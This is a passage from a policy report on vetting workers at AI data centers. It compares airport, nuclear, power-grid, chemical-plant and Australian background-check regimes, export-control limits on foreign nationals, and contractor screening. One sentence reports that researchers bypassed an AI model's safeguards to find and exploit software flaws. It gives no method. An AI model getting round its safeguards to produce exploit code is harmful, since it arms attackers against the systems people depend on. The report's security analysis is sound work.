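Suppose the network administrator from the previous section applies for a job maintaining an airport's door-control system. *Airport Security*, Part 1542 of the federal transportation regulations, sets the rules. The airport first checks two forms of identification, at least one issued by a government and at least one with a photo. The administrator signs a statement that they have no disqualifying conviction, and deliberately lying in it is a federal crime. The airport then takes fingerprints and sends them to TSA, which passes them to the FBI and returns any criminal record to the airport.

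The airport compares that record with a list of 28 kinds of crime, including murder, espionage, robbery, extortion, drug dealing, and felonies such as theft, fraud and bribery. A conviction for a listed crime in the ten years before the application disqualifies the applicant, as does a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. An arrest alone does not disqualify the applicant, but the airport must investigate if the record shows an arrest for a listed crime without an outcome.

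The administrator's nine-year-old drug conviction could therefore decide the case. If it was for dealing, or for felony possession with a maximum sentence of more than a year, the airport must refuse the badge. Misdemeanor possession doesn't count. Ten years after the conviction, the airport can issue the badge either way. The brother in a foreign ministry would probably never come up.

Separately, TSA software compares each applicant's name, address, passport number and other details with an extract from the terrorism watchlist, and analysts review possible matches. The software repeats the comparison for every badge holder whenever the watchlist changes, sometimes many times a day. The airport checks that the applicant may work in the United States, and TSA then checks that anyone born abroad is in the country lawfully.

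A worker with a suspicious match does not always lose the badge. Another agency may ask TSA to leave it active to avoid disturbing an investigation, according to *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (2015), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Investigators might well want the same for a suspected spy at an AI data center. The operator would then have someone in its machine halls whom the government distrusts, and might not know it. An AI vetting law should say who may decide to leave such a worker's access active and what protection the operator gets in the meantime.

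The regulation sets no deadline for issuing a badge. Simple applications usually take a few days to a few weeks, compared with more than six months for a contractor's Secret clearance.

If the FBI record shows a disqualifying crime, the airport must tell the applicant and provide a copy of the record on request. The applicant can dispute the record's accuracy, but cannot argue that the crime should no longer disqualify them. They have 30 days to notify the airport that they intend to correct the record. The airport then needs a revised FBI record or a certified court document before it can grant access.

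Badge holders must report any new disqualifying conviction within 24 hours and hand back the badge. The airport must audit the employment-history investigations behind its badges, and TSA must make sure airports keep adequate control over approving, issuing and accounting for badges, according to DHS OIG (2016). Airlines can run the criminal check on their own staff and certify the result, in which case the airport may not demand to see the record.

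### The 73 workers TSA missed

For the 2015 audit, the inspector general asked the National Counterterrorism Center to compare the 900,000 badge holders with its own database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). The comparison turned up 73 people with terrorism-related codes whom TSA had not identified. They worked for major airlines, airport vendors and other employers, and all of them had active badges.

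The records were missing from the extract that TSA's matching software searched, so the software was not at fault. TIDE holds classified information about people with suspected links to international terrorism. Only records with enough evidence and identifying detail go on to the consolidated watchlist, so some codes existed only in TIDE. Government policy also withheld certain other codes from airport vetting. TSA knew that codes were missing, and in 2014 its administrator had authorized staff to request some of them. The request still had to go through the Department of Homeland Security to an interagency committee.

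The 73 badge holders may not have been dangerous. Inspector General Roth told Congress in *Securing Our Skies* (2016) that TSA had reviewed them all and found no threat to transportation. TSA had an obvious interest in that answer, but a code in TIDE is also much weaker than proof that someone is dangerous. The 73 were about one in every 12,000 badge holders. At that rate, 50 data centers that each vetted 150 people would probably have at most one such person among them. The rate is a poor guide to the number of spies, however, because a foreign intelligence service chooses where to send its people.

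The government closed at least part of the gap. By January 2016, TSA had satisfied the inspector general that it had dealt with the missing codes, though the details are not public. A law passed in July 2016 required TSA to agree with the watchlisting agencies on which codes it needs, according to *Americas Airports The Threat From Within* (2017), a House Homeland Security Committee report.

The audit was more critical of the airports' share of the work. Since 2004, TSA had questioned nearly 29,000 applicants about their immigration status and refused more than 4,800 of them, about one in six. The airports had already approved all of those applicants as authorized to work. TSA's annual inspections covered as few as 1 percent of applications, and inspectors usually saw photocopies, which make forged documents harder to spot. TSA's files had no Social Security number for about 87,000 active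 workers. A Social Security number is one of the best ways to match a person to a record, but privacy law did not let TSA require it.

TSA fixed some of these problems within months. Its inspectors began examining original documents, and it told airports to deactivate badges promptly when a worker's permission to work ended. It also prepared a trial of the FBI's Rap Back alerts, because airports had depended on workers to report their own convictions. TSA also planned more covert tests of airports' access controls in 2017, according to GAO (2017).

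The handoff between TSA and the airports was still failing a decade later. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reported in November that auditors had found TSA failing to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. The regulation already requires an airport to deny entry as soon as someone's authorization ends, so the problem was implementation. A data-center regulator could reduce the risk by requiring door and login systems that stay locked until the government approves someone and automatically cut off access when it withdraws approval.

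Regulators should also plan for audits of the government's part of the vetting. Roth testified that it took 18 months to get an agreement for the comparison with TIDE, even with the counterterrorism center's full cooperation, because a law restricts how agencies match personal data. An AI vetting law could give auditors the power to match this data from the start.

### A fixed list or judgment of the whole person

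An airport checks a worker's criminal record against a list of disqualifying crimes, while a nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs everything the plant has learned about the worker. Using a list is faster. Suppose 60 of the 600 refit workers at the example site have criminal records. If weighing each case took two hours, one official would need 120 hours, or three weeks. Checking each record against a list might take ten minutes, or ten hours for all 60.

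| | Fixed list of crimes | Judgment of the whole person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes once the record arrives, unless an outcome is missing | Slower, because the official needs all the results before approving anyone |
| Consistency | Same list everywhere, though state criminal laws differ | Varies with the official and the company |
| Fairness | Applicants can predict the result but cannot argue that they have changed | Applicants can explain themselves, but bias is harder to detect |
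| What it misses | Debts, foreign ties, older convictions and crimes not on the list | Problems the official misreads or the investigation never finds |

The list can produce different results for two applicants who did the same thing, because possessing the same amount of a drug can be a felony in one state and a misdemeanor in another. The ten-year limit runs from the conviction, so someone who served eleven years for murder would pass on the day of release. The 2016 law required TSA to propose a 15-year limit and a bar on anyone released from prison for a listed crime within the past five years. As of June 2026, the regulation still set the limit at ten years from conviction.

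Judgment handles such cases better, but it also lets companies make exceptions for people they badly want. An AI developer that has spent months recruiting a firmware specialist may be tempted to overlook a fraud conviction. With a list, the security manager can tell the executives that the law does not allow it. A list in federal law could also spare operators some conflict with fair-chance hiring laws, which limit how employers use criminal records.

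Neither method would reliably stop a well-prepared spy, but the nuclear official at least sees debts and references, which might reveal a motive or a false history.

AI data centers should probably use a short list of disqualifying crimes for everyone with unescorted access, plus individual judgment for people who can reach weights, keys or firmware. The airport list would need rewriting first. It includes aircraft registration offenses, which are irrelevant, but does not specifically name computer intrusion, theft of trade secrets or export-control violations. Some of those crimes would count as felony theft or fraud, but a misdemeanor conviction for breaking into a former employer's network might not. Old drug convictions should carry less weight, because they are weak evidence of whether a technician would steal a drive.

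A list of disqualifying crimes can also allow exceptions. TSA's credential for port workers permanently bars people convicted of espionage or treason, but lets applicants with many other convictions ask for a waiver. If AI regulators adopted that approach, a government office should decide who gets a waiver, since the operator would be under pressure to fill the job.

### The power grid's standard

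Utilities check their own staff under CIP-004, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the corporation's standards, and utilities that break them can face penalties. CIP-004 covers people, including contractors, who have electronic access or unescorted physical access to the more important grid control systems.

Before granting access, the utility must confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history. The search must cover the person's current home and anywhere else they lived for at least six consecutive months in that period. If the utility cannot check the full seven years, it must search as far back as it can and record why it could not complete the search. It repeats the assessment at least every seven years. The standard does not list disqualifying crimes, so each utility sets its own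 criteria.

CIP-004 does not give utilities access to FBI files or watchlists, and they generally hire commercial screening companies that search court records. The standard therefore has the same limits as other private vetting, but an AI data center could adopt it now without a new law. It would suit staff at the example site who enter the machine halls but cannot access the weights, at least until Congress authorized something stronger.

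### The chemical-plant program

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk chemical plants to check the identity, criminal record and work authorization of people with access to sensitive areas. Plants also had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, as Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press. They could not search the terrorist watchlist themselves, but they could send names to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against the list.

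The program ended on July 28, 2023, because Congress let its legal authority expire. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but a senator blocked the bill just before the recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The senator, Rand Paul, objected that nobody had properly reviewed the program's cost and effectiveness, according to Florida Politics' *Laurel Lee continues leadership on anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities* (2024).

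Jen Easterly, then head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that every day without renewal created "greater and greater risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023). CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* encourages plants to keep up their security but says the agency can no longer inspect them or enforce the rules. The program still appears to be lapsed in December 2026, more than three years later.

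A chemical company can still pay for a search of court records, but it has no substitute for the government's watchlist check. An AI data center would have the same problem if its license depended on a federal program that expired. Legislators could avoid this by making the vetting authority permanent in the licensing law, or at least by specifying what operators must do if it lapses. They should also require regular published reviews of what the checks find, which would answer Paul's objection before it could stop the program.

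### Australia's AusCheck

AusCheck is an Australian government service that coordinates background checks on workers at airports, ports and other important sites. It can also check workers at some data centers. AusCheck's *About the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP)* lists "data storage or processing" among the kinds of infrastructure the program covers, along with electricity, gas and payment systems.

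The law defines that category fairly narrowly. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australian Government, 2025) has a separate section on data storage and processing, which broadly covers commercial providers that serve governments or handle important business data for other critical-infrastructure companies. A data center that rents computing power to a bank could qualify, but a site where a developer only trains its own models probably would not.

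An operator first identifies its critical workers, whose absence or misconduct could seriously damage the facility. If it wants AusCheck to vet them, it must say so in the risk-management program that the law requires it to keep. AusCheck then has partner agencies run checks, which can include a criminal-record search and a security assessment by Australia's domestic intelligence service. The operator considers the results and decides whether to grant access.

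AusCheck's *Apply for a critical infrastructure background check* tells workers to apply at least six weeks before they need access, though most applications take less time. The operator's program sets how long each check remains valid. According to its *Privacy notice for critical infrastructure*, AusCheck can also update its advice if the original proves inaccurate or incomplete.

Some operators are subject to an "enhanced" program, under which workers with access to critical components need either an AusCheck background check or a relevant security clearance. Most operators may manage the risk from their staff in other ways.

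Of the systems in this section, AusCheck comes closest to what AI data centers need. It lets a private company benefit from an intelligence check without doing classified work, and it usually takes weeks instead of months. A US version could provide the partial government investigation that some AI security specialists have proposed for sensitive AI staff. But the check would depend on the quality of the government's intelligence files, so a recruit with no known link to a foreign intelligence service could still pass.

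### The legal authority behind each system

Each system that uses closed government records needed a law to open them:

| System | Closed government records | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Airport badge | FBI records, terrorism watchlist, immigration records | Federal statute that requires the checks |
| CIP-004 | None | Federal law makes the standard binding but opens no records |
| CFATS | Terrorism watchlist | Federal statute, expired in July 2023 |
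| AusCheck | Criminal and intelligence records | AusCheck and critical-infrastructure laws, regulations from 2023, and a provision in the operator's own risk program |

The airport law, *Employment investigations and restrictions* in the U.S. Code, is the obvious American model. It requires a criminal-record check and a review of other government and international records "to the extent determined practicable". Similar wording in an AI law could leave a gap like the one behind the 73 airport workers, because agencies could decide that it was impractical to share their most sensitive files. Congress should explicitly allow the vetting agency to search counterintelligence records, and to require Social Security numbers so that it can match people to records reliably.

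A general statute may not be enough to authorize vetting of a company's workers. In Australia, for example, AusCheck can vet them only if the company's risk program permits it (Australian Government, 2023). A US license could include that permission automatically, so that an operator could not opt out by omitting it from its security plan.

States could do part of this without waiting for Congress. A 1972 federal law lets a state agency get FBI records for licensing and employment decisions if a state statute authorizes it and the US attorney general approves. A state that licensed AI data centers could use this law to check technicians' criminal records and tell operators who was eligible. The state could not see federal intelligence files, so the people who hold the model weights would still need a federal check.

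## Vetting foreign-national technicians

Every check described so far works best on people who have spent years in the United States. A technician who moved from Poland two years ago may have no FBI record, little credit history and former employers who answer only in Polish. This leaves the operator with little evidence of whether the technician is trustworthy. US law usually forbids operators from avoiding the problem by hiring only citizens.

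### Citizenship rules in each system

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, so even long-term permanent residents are ineligible. The one exception is a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen with special expertise see specific classified information for a particular project. Under Executive Order 12968, the agency needs a compelling reason, and investigators must be able to cover the person's past ten years. The person may see only what the government would be willing to release to their country of citizenship, and the rules for contractors exclude Top Secret information. A British chip designer might qualify, but a technician who replaces drives almost certainly would not, because plenty of citizens can do that work.

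Nuclear plants can give foreign nationals unescorted access after verifying their immigration status. The NRC reminded plants of this in a February 2026 notice about "non-immigrant" workers, people admitted to the United States temporarily. PRIA's *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026), a digest of the notice, explains that a plant must confirm the status a worker claims before granting or restoring access. Plants can check this through SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security service. SAVE may show that a visitor is not eligible for employment even though the visitor may lawfully do business in the country. This could happen with an engineer sent by a foreign manufacturer to install its equipment. The plant may then weigh other information, and in an emergency it may use other means that NRC rules allow. AI data centers would probably face the same difficulty with visiting vendor engineers.

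| System | Foreign nationals | Check related to nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Excluded, apart from limited access authorizations | Investigators must be able to cover the past ten years |
| Nuclear plant | Admitted | Operator verifies immigration status |
| Airport badge | Admitted | Airport checks permission to work; TSA checks lawful presence |
| CIP-004 (power grid) | Admitted | None |

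An immigration check shows that someone is allowed to be in the country and perhaps to work there, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would steal a drive.

### Why records abroad are hard to check

FBI files mostly cover arrests in the United States. Many other countries issue police certificates, but often only to the person concerned, who could give the employer a forgery. Some countries have no reliable national register. A name can be spelled several ways in another alphabet, so a search can miss a conviction or find someone else's. A conviction may also be for something that is not a crime in the United States, such as criticizing the government.

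A patient investigator can solve some of these ordinary difficulties, but vetting is harder when the technician's own government is the adversary. It may control the records an employer would ask for, including the police certificate. Requesting them could also alert that government that one of its citizens is about to get access to something valuable.

When records are missing, the nuclear and power-grid rules mainly require operators to document their attempts to find them. An operator can therefore have a compliant file that contains almost nothing about the applicant's life before coming to the United States.

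Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for staff at international offices among their unresolved questions. "Equivalent" could mean collecting the same documents, which is often impossible, or covering the same number of years. An operator needs the same confidence in the result, and may have to use different evidence to get it. British government vetting relies partly on residence. Applicants are normally expected to have lived in the United Kingdom for about five years for the middle level and ten for the highest. An advantage of a residence rule is that it treats a citizen who has just spent eight years abroad the same way as a newcomer, since investigators would have trouble checking either. But it also turns away honest people who have recently moved.

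### Deemed exports

Export law may limit what an operator can show a foreign national, even one it has decided to trust. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most export controls on commercial technology. Its *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled plans to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as sending the plans to China.

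"Foreign person" is narrower here than "foreign national" because it excludes permanent residents (green-card holders) and certain protected people, including refugees and those with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For other foreign nationals, the employer needs a license only if it would need one to export the same technology to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, according to the bureau's licensing guidelines. An Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if they keep Indian citizenship, as another edition of the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains. The separate rules for military technology, known as ITAR, are stricter because they count a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

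Hall technicians probably need little controlled technology. Someone who replaces a drive by following a published manual receives none. But confidential repair documents for an advanced chip could be controlled, and so could the design files that a firmware administrator uses.

Companies handle this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, lists six elements that BIS looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At the example site, the operator would first identify the rooms, files and systems that hold controlled technology. It would then determine which people with access are foreign persons and whether their nationalities trigger a license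 requirement. Anyone whose access requires a license would continue other work but stay away from that material until the license arrived.

AI models complicate these plans because they can produce controlled information on demand. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive controlled technical data that no existing file contains. In other industries, companies log who opened which files. Just Security recommends that AI labs instead log users' prompts and the models' outputs.

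Each license application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people. Some technology is exempt from licensing for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licenses for them. Just Security suggests that labs keep such employees out of weapons-related tests but let them keep using the models for other work.

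### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreign nationals off from entire models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later it received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not verify users' nationality in that time, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's account of the dispute, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

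Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use Anthropic's models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

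The government was concerned about the models' hacking ability and had not accused any foreign employee of misconduct. But the letter required a license to release the models to any foreign person, so foreign employees lost access along with the customers. Under the usual export definitions, the requirement should not have applied to permanent residents, though this made no practical difference once the models were offline for everyone. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, as are many at the other major labs.

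The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm points out that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. The military-intelligence rule had never been used to require a license for every foreign person.

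Lutnick partly relented on June 26. A second letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left in place the restrictions on Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had built for the public. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

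On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane stresses that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

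The episode left the department's authority unsettled. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to explain its legal basis and criteria, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In July, the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Spencer Fane represented that customer, which may bias its view of the dispute.

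### Later action

As of early December 2026, no similar ban on foreign employees appears to be in force. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reported that in August the White House invited AI executives to discuss its voluntary system for reviewing models before release. That system does not cover staff.

On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that it had never enforced. That removed the specific export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A US operator therefore cannot cite that classification as a reason to deny a foreign administrator access to weights. The main new restrictions, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), depend on where a data center's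 customers are headquartered, not on its employees' nationality. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

Commerce could still send another letter, and a data center should plan for that. Suppose a quarter of the technical staff at the example site are foreign persons under export law. The leanest arrangement for the site relied on three administrators to run the system that approves everyone else's access. If the three were chosen at random from the technical staff, there is a 58 percent chance that a letter would make at least one lose access overnight. The operator could reduce this risk by training substitutes in advance and keeping a current record of who counts as a foreign person. It should not refuse to hire non-citizens, because that would often be illegal.

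### Limits on citizenship and national-origin rules

The main federal law on citizenship discrimination is section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code. It applies to employers with at least four employees and covers hiring, firing and recruitment. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Workers on temporary visas, such as the H-1B visa for skilled professionals, cannot bring a citizenship-status claim under this section. But some federal courts let non-citizens sue private employers under section 1981, an older civil-rights law on contracts.

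Section 1324b protects almost exactly the same people that the deemed-export rule exempts. An operator that rejects a permanent resident "because of export controls" is therefore usually wrong about both laws.

Employers have often made this mistake. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, agreed to a settlement in 2021 after the Justice Department found that it had considered only citizens for mechanic jobs in Florida without a legal reason. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the department found that its export-compliance checks had placed extra demands on permanent residents, who had to show an unexpired foreign passport. The department advises employers to keep export questions separate from the paperwork that proves permission to work. It also sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025 without a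 ruling on whether the company had discriminated.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers with at least 15 employees and forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that national origin does not include citizenship, but an employer cannot use a citizenship rule as a disguise for excluding people of a particular origin. The example site would almost certainly violate Title VII if it accepted a firmware administrator born in Ohio but rejected an equally qualified naturalized citizen for being born in Iran.

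Both laws have security exceptions. Section 1324b permits citizenship discrimination when an employer must discriminate to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Title VII lets an employer turn someone away if the job, or access to the premises, is subject to a national-security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the person has not met it. Neither exception covers a company's own security policy or a voluntary standard such as SL5.

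### What an explicit license condition would change

Suppose Congress made it a license condition that operators give only US citizens access to unencrypted model weights. An operator would have to reject permanent residents whom it must now consider for jobs with that access. If a rejected applicant complained, the operator could cite the license condition instead of defending its own suspicion.

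| Applicant | Citizenship protection under section 1324b | Deemed-export license | If the license requires citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen | Yes | Not needed | Eligible |
| Permanent resident | Usually | Not needed | Operator must refuse |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | Not needed | Operator must refuse |
| H-1B worker | No | Depends on country and technology | Operator must refuse |

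The condition's wording would matter. Under a condition to "consider foreign ties," operators would not have to reject anyone on citizenship grounds, so an operator that did might fall outside the exception. The same problem could arise if the regulator merely approved a security plan in which the operator had chosen to hire only citizens. The condition should specify which jobs it covers, whether permanent residents and refugees qualify, and that naturalized citizens do.

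Congress should also put the rule in the statute instead of leaving it to the licensing agency. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that barred non-citizens from most federal jobs. The Court reasoned that the commission could not justify so broad a rule with foreign-policy interests outside its responsibilities, but suggested that Congress or the president might have more authority to impose one. A state licensing rule would be even harder to defend, because courts are generally skeptical of state laws that disadvantage permanent residents, and Title VII's security exception requires a federal program.

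A condition could also require every applicant for a top-level job, regardless of citizenship, to pass a check of foreign contacts. The operator would then have a legal duty to ask about those contacts, and the check would also cover someone born in Ohio whose business partner works for a foreign ministry.

### The case for excluding some nationalities

Some lawmakers want to exclude nationals of particular countries from sensitive sites. In June 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Department to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS. The senators cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025 and called the access "a systemic exposure". They have also introduced the GATE Act, a bill to limit access by people from adversarial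 countries.

The senators point to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. On this view, a technician's honesty offers only limited protection, because an honest person may still give in if officials threaten their parents in Shanghai. An interview before hiring cannot rule that out. The argument is stronger because Chinese records are hard to check and nobody can take back copied weights.

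The number of visits measures how much access Chinese nationals have, not how often anyone misuses it. Nationality is also an imprecise measure of how exposed someone is to pressure from a foreign government. A naturalized American may still have parents in Shanghai, while a Chinese citizen who grew up in California may have no close relatives in China. A foreign intelligence service that knows about the ban can instead recruit a U.S. citizen who is in debt.

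### The case for judging contacts and conduct

ITAR already offers an alternative for some transfers of military technology, under which a company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk. A proposal in Just Security would have AI labs adapt this test and screen people more deeply the more sensitive their access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something closer to a clearance investigation.

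A test of contacts looks at what makes a person vulnerable, but much of the evidence comes from the applicant. A trained agent will leave out a paid consulting job for a foreign ministry that a careless applicant might mention. Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give labs only a recommendation on access, possibly through the vetting help that NSPM-11 allows. This could also reduce conflicts with California's law on background reports. Without the government's help, the test would be better at finding people under obvious pressure than at finding spies.

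### How much AI work depends on people from abroad

Opponents of exclusion warn that it would drive away the people who build the models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. That figure includes many naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a ban on non-citizens would affect a smaller share. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China actively recruits researchers, so some of those US labs turned away might go to work for Chinese companies.

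Visa data support the same general conclusion, but the figures vary widely with the definition of an AI job. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the new H-1B positions the Labor Department certified for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2025 were in occupations connected to AI. Software developers alone made up 60 percent, and many of them probably never work on a frontier model. Certification also comes before the visa petition, so not every position led to an approved visa. With a much narrower definition, the Economic Innovation Group estimated that nearly a thousand people who received H-1B visas in 2024 worked in AI. They made up 1.12 percent of approvals, almost 19 times AI's 0.06 percent share of all US jobs. Neither source gives the number of foreign nationals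 at a particular lab, and the labs do not publish those figures.

These numbers describe researchers and engineers, and no comparable data seem to exist for hall technicians. H-1B jobs normally require a specialized bachelor's degree, so a technician who replaces drives would rarely qualify. Immigrants made up about 19 percent of the US labor force in 2024, and roughly half of immigrants are naturalized. If hall technicians matched those averages, about 25 of the 130 people who enter the halls unescorted at the example site would be immigrants, and about 12 of those would be non-citizens. The true numbers could easily be half or double that, and they probably vary a lot by region.

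Because few technicians can get H-1B visas, many of those 12 would probably be permanent residents or refugees. A citizens-only rule for the halls would therefore mostly exclude people whom section 1324b protects and for whom the operator needs no export license. It would also add little security if the drives are encrypted and the technicians have no keys. Immigration checks, ordinary vetting and an escort for anyone whose history the operator cannot verify would be more proportionate. Supervision can work remotely, but Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" for engineers abroad showed that it is weak when the escort does not understand the work.

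The argument about talent is weaker for people who hold weights or keys. Fifty sites with twenty such people each would need only 1,000, and most of these jobs require careful administrators rather than world-leading researchers. If Congress wants to exclude some nationalities anywhere, these jobs are the most defensible place to do it, although a government check that included intelligence files would be fairer and probably more effective. Researchers are harder to replace, and many of them can work without ever holding a copy of the weights. Restricting what they can copy and reviewing their contacts makes more sense than excluding them by nationality.

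## Contractors, vendor engineers and escorts

Vetting takes weeks or months, but many of the people who work on a data center stay for only a day. Suppose a cooling pump at the example site fails, and only the manufacturer's engineers know how to repair it. The manufacturer sends someone from a service company, and the operator learns that person's name an hour before they arrive, which is too late to vet them.

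Vendors have to enter even the most sensitive halls to do maintenance, according to *Managing data center access* (2019), a report from the Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory organization. Vetting is even harder on large projects, because several employers may stand between the operator and the worker. A builder might hire an electrical firm that gets forty electricians from an agency, and each company may assume that another has checked them. An agency electrician may also have had nine employers in three years, none of whom knew them well enough to give a useful reference.

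### Who is responsible for a contractor's screening

A nuclear plant may accept a contractor's or vendor's screening program in place of some or all of its own checks. But under the rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, "only a licensee shall grant an individual unescorted access", and the licensee remains responsible for that access. An AI license should copy this arrangement. Otherwise, after a theft, the operator could blame the builder, who could blame an agency unknown to the regulator.

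The operator also needs the right to see the contractor's evidence. Airports lack this right when an airline certifies its own workers. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to keep lists of qualified suppliers, assess those suppliers continuously and require them to apply the security requirements to their subcontractors.

A contract clause that requires screening does little if nobody checks that the screening was done. Between 2020 and 2024, Erick Prince's company, Taggcar, contracted to supply US companies with "certified" IT workers. According to the Justice Department, Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities. He pleaded guilty in November 2025. The wider scheme obtained work from more than 64 companies. Customers could not have relied on Taggcar to confirm its own screening, because Prince was taking part in the fraud.

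Nuclear plants audit off-site screening contractors about once a year, but a data-center refit might be over by then, so an AI operator should audit a sample of files before the first shift. It should choose the files itself, since a contractor might offer only its best ones. It should then call some of the former employers again, ask the court-record company directly whether it ran the search, and compare the photograph in the file with the person at the gate.

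If 60 of the 600 refit workers had defective files, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only 12 had defective files, the chance would fall to 46 percent. An audit of this size can therefore expose a careless contractor, but it would probably miss a single planted worker. The contract should also require the contractor to give notice before substituting one worker for another and to report dismissals the same day.

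### North Korean workers under other people's names

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of these workers and estimates that their government takes 85 to 90 percent of their earnings. The workers raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (the DPRK is North Korea). In July 2026 the United States and ten allies warned companies about the practice, according to The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026).

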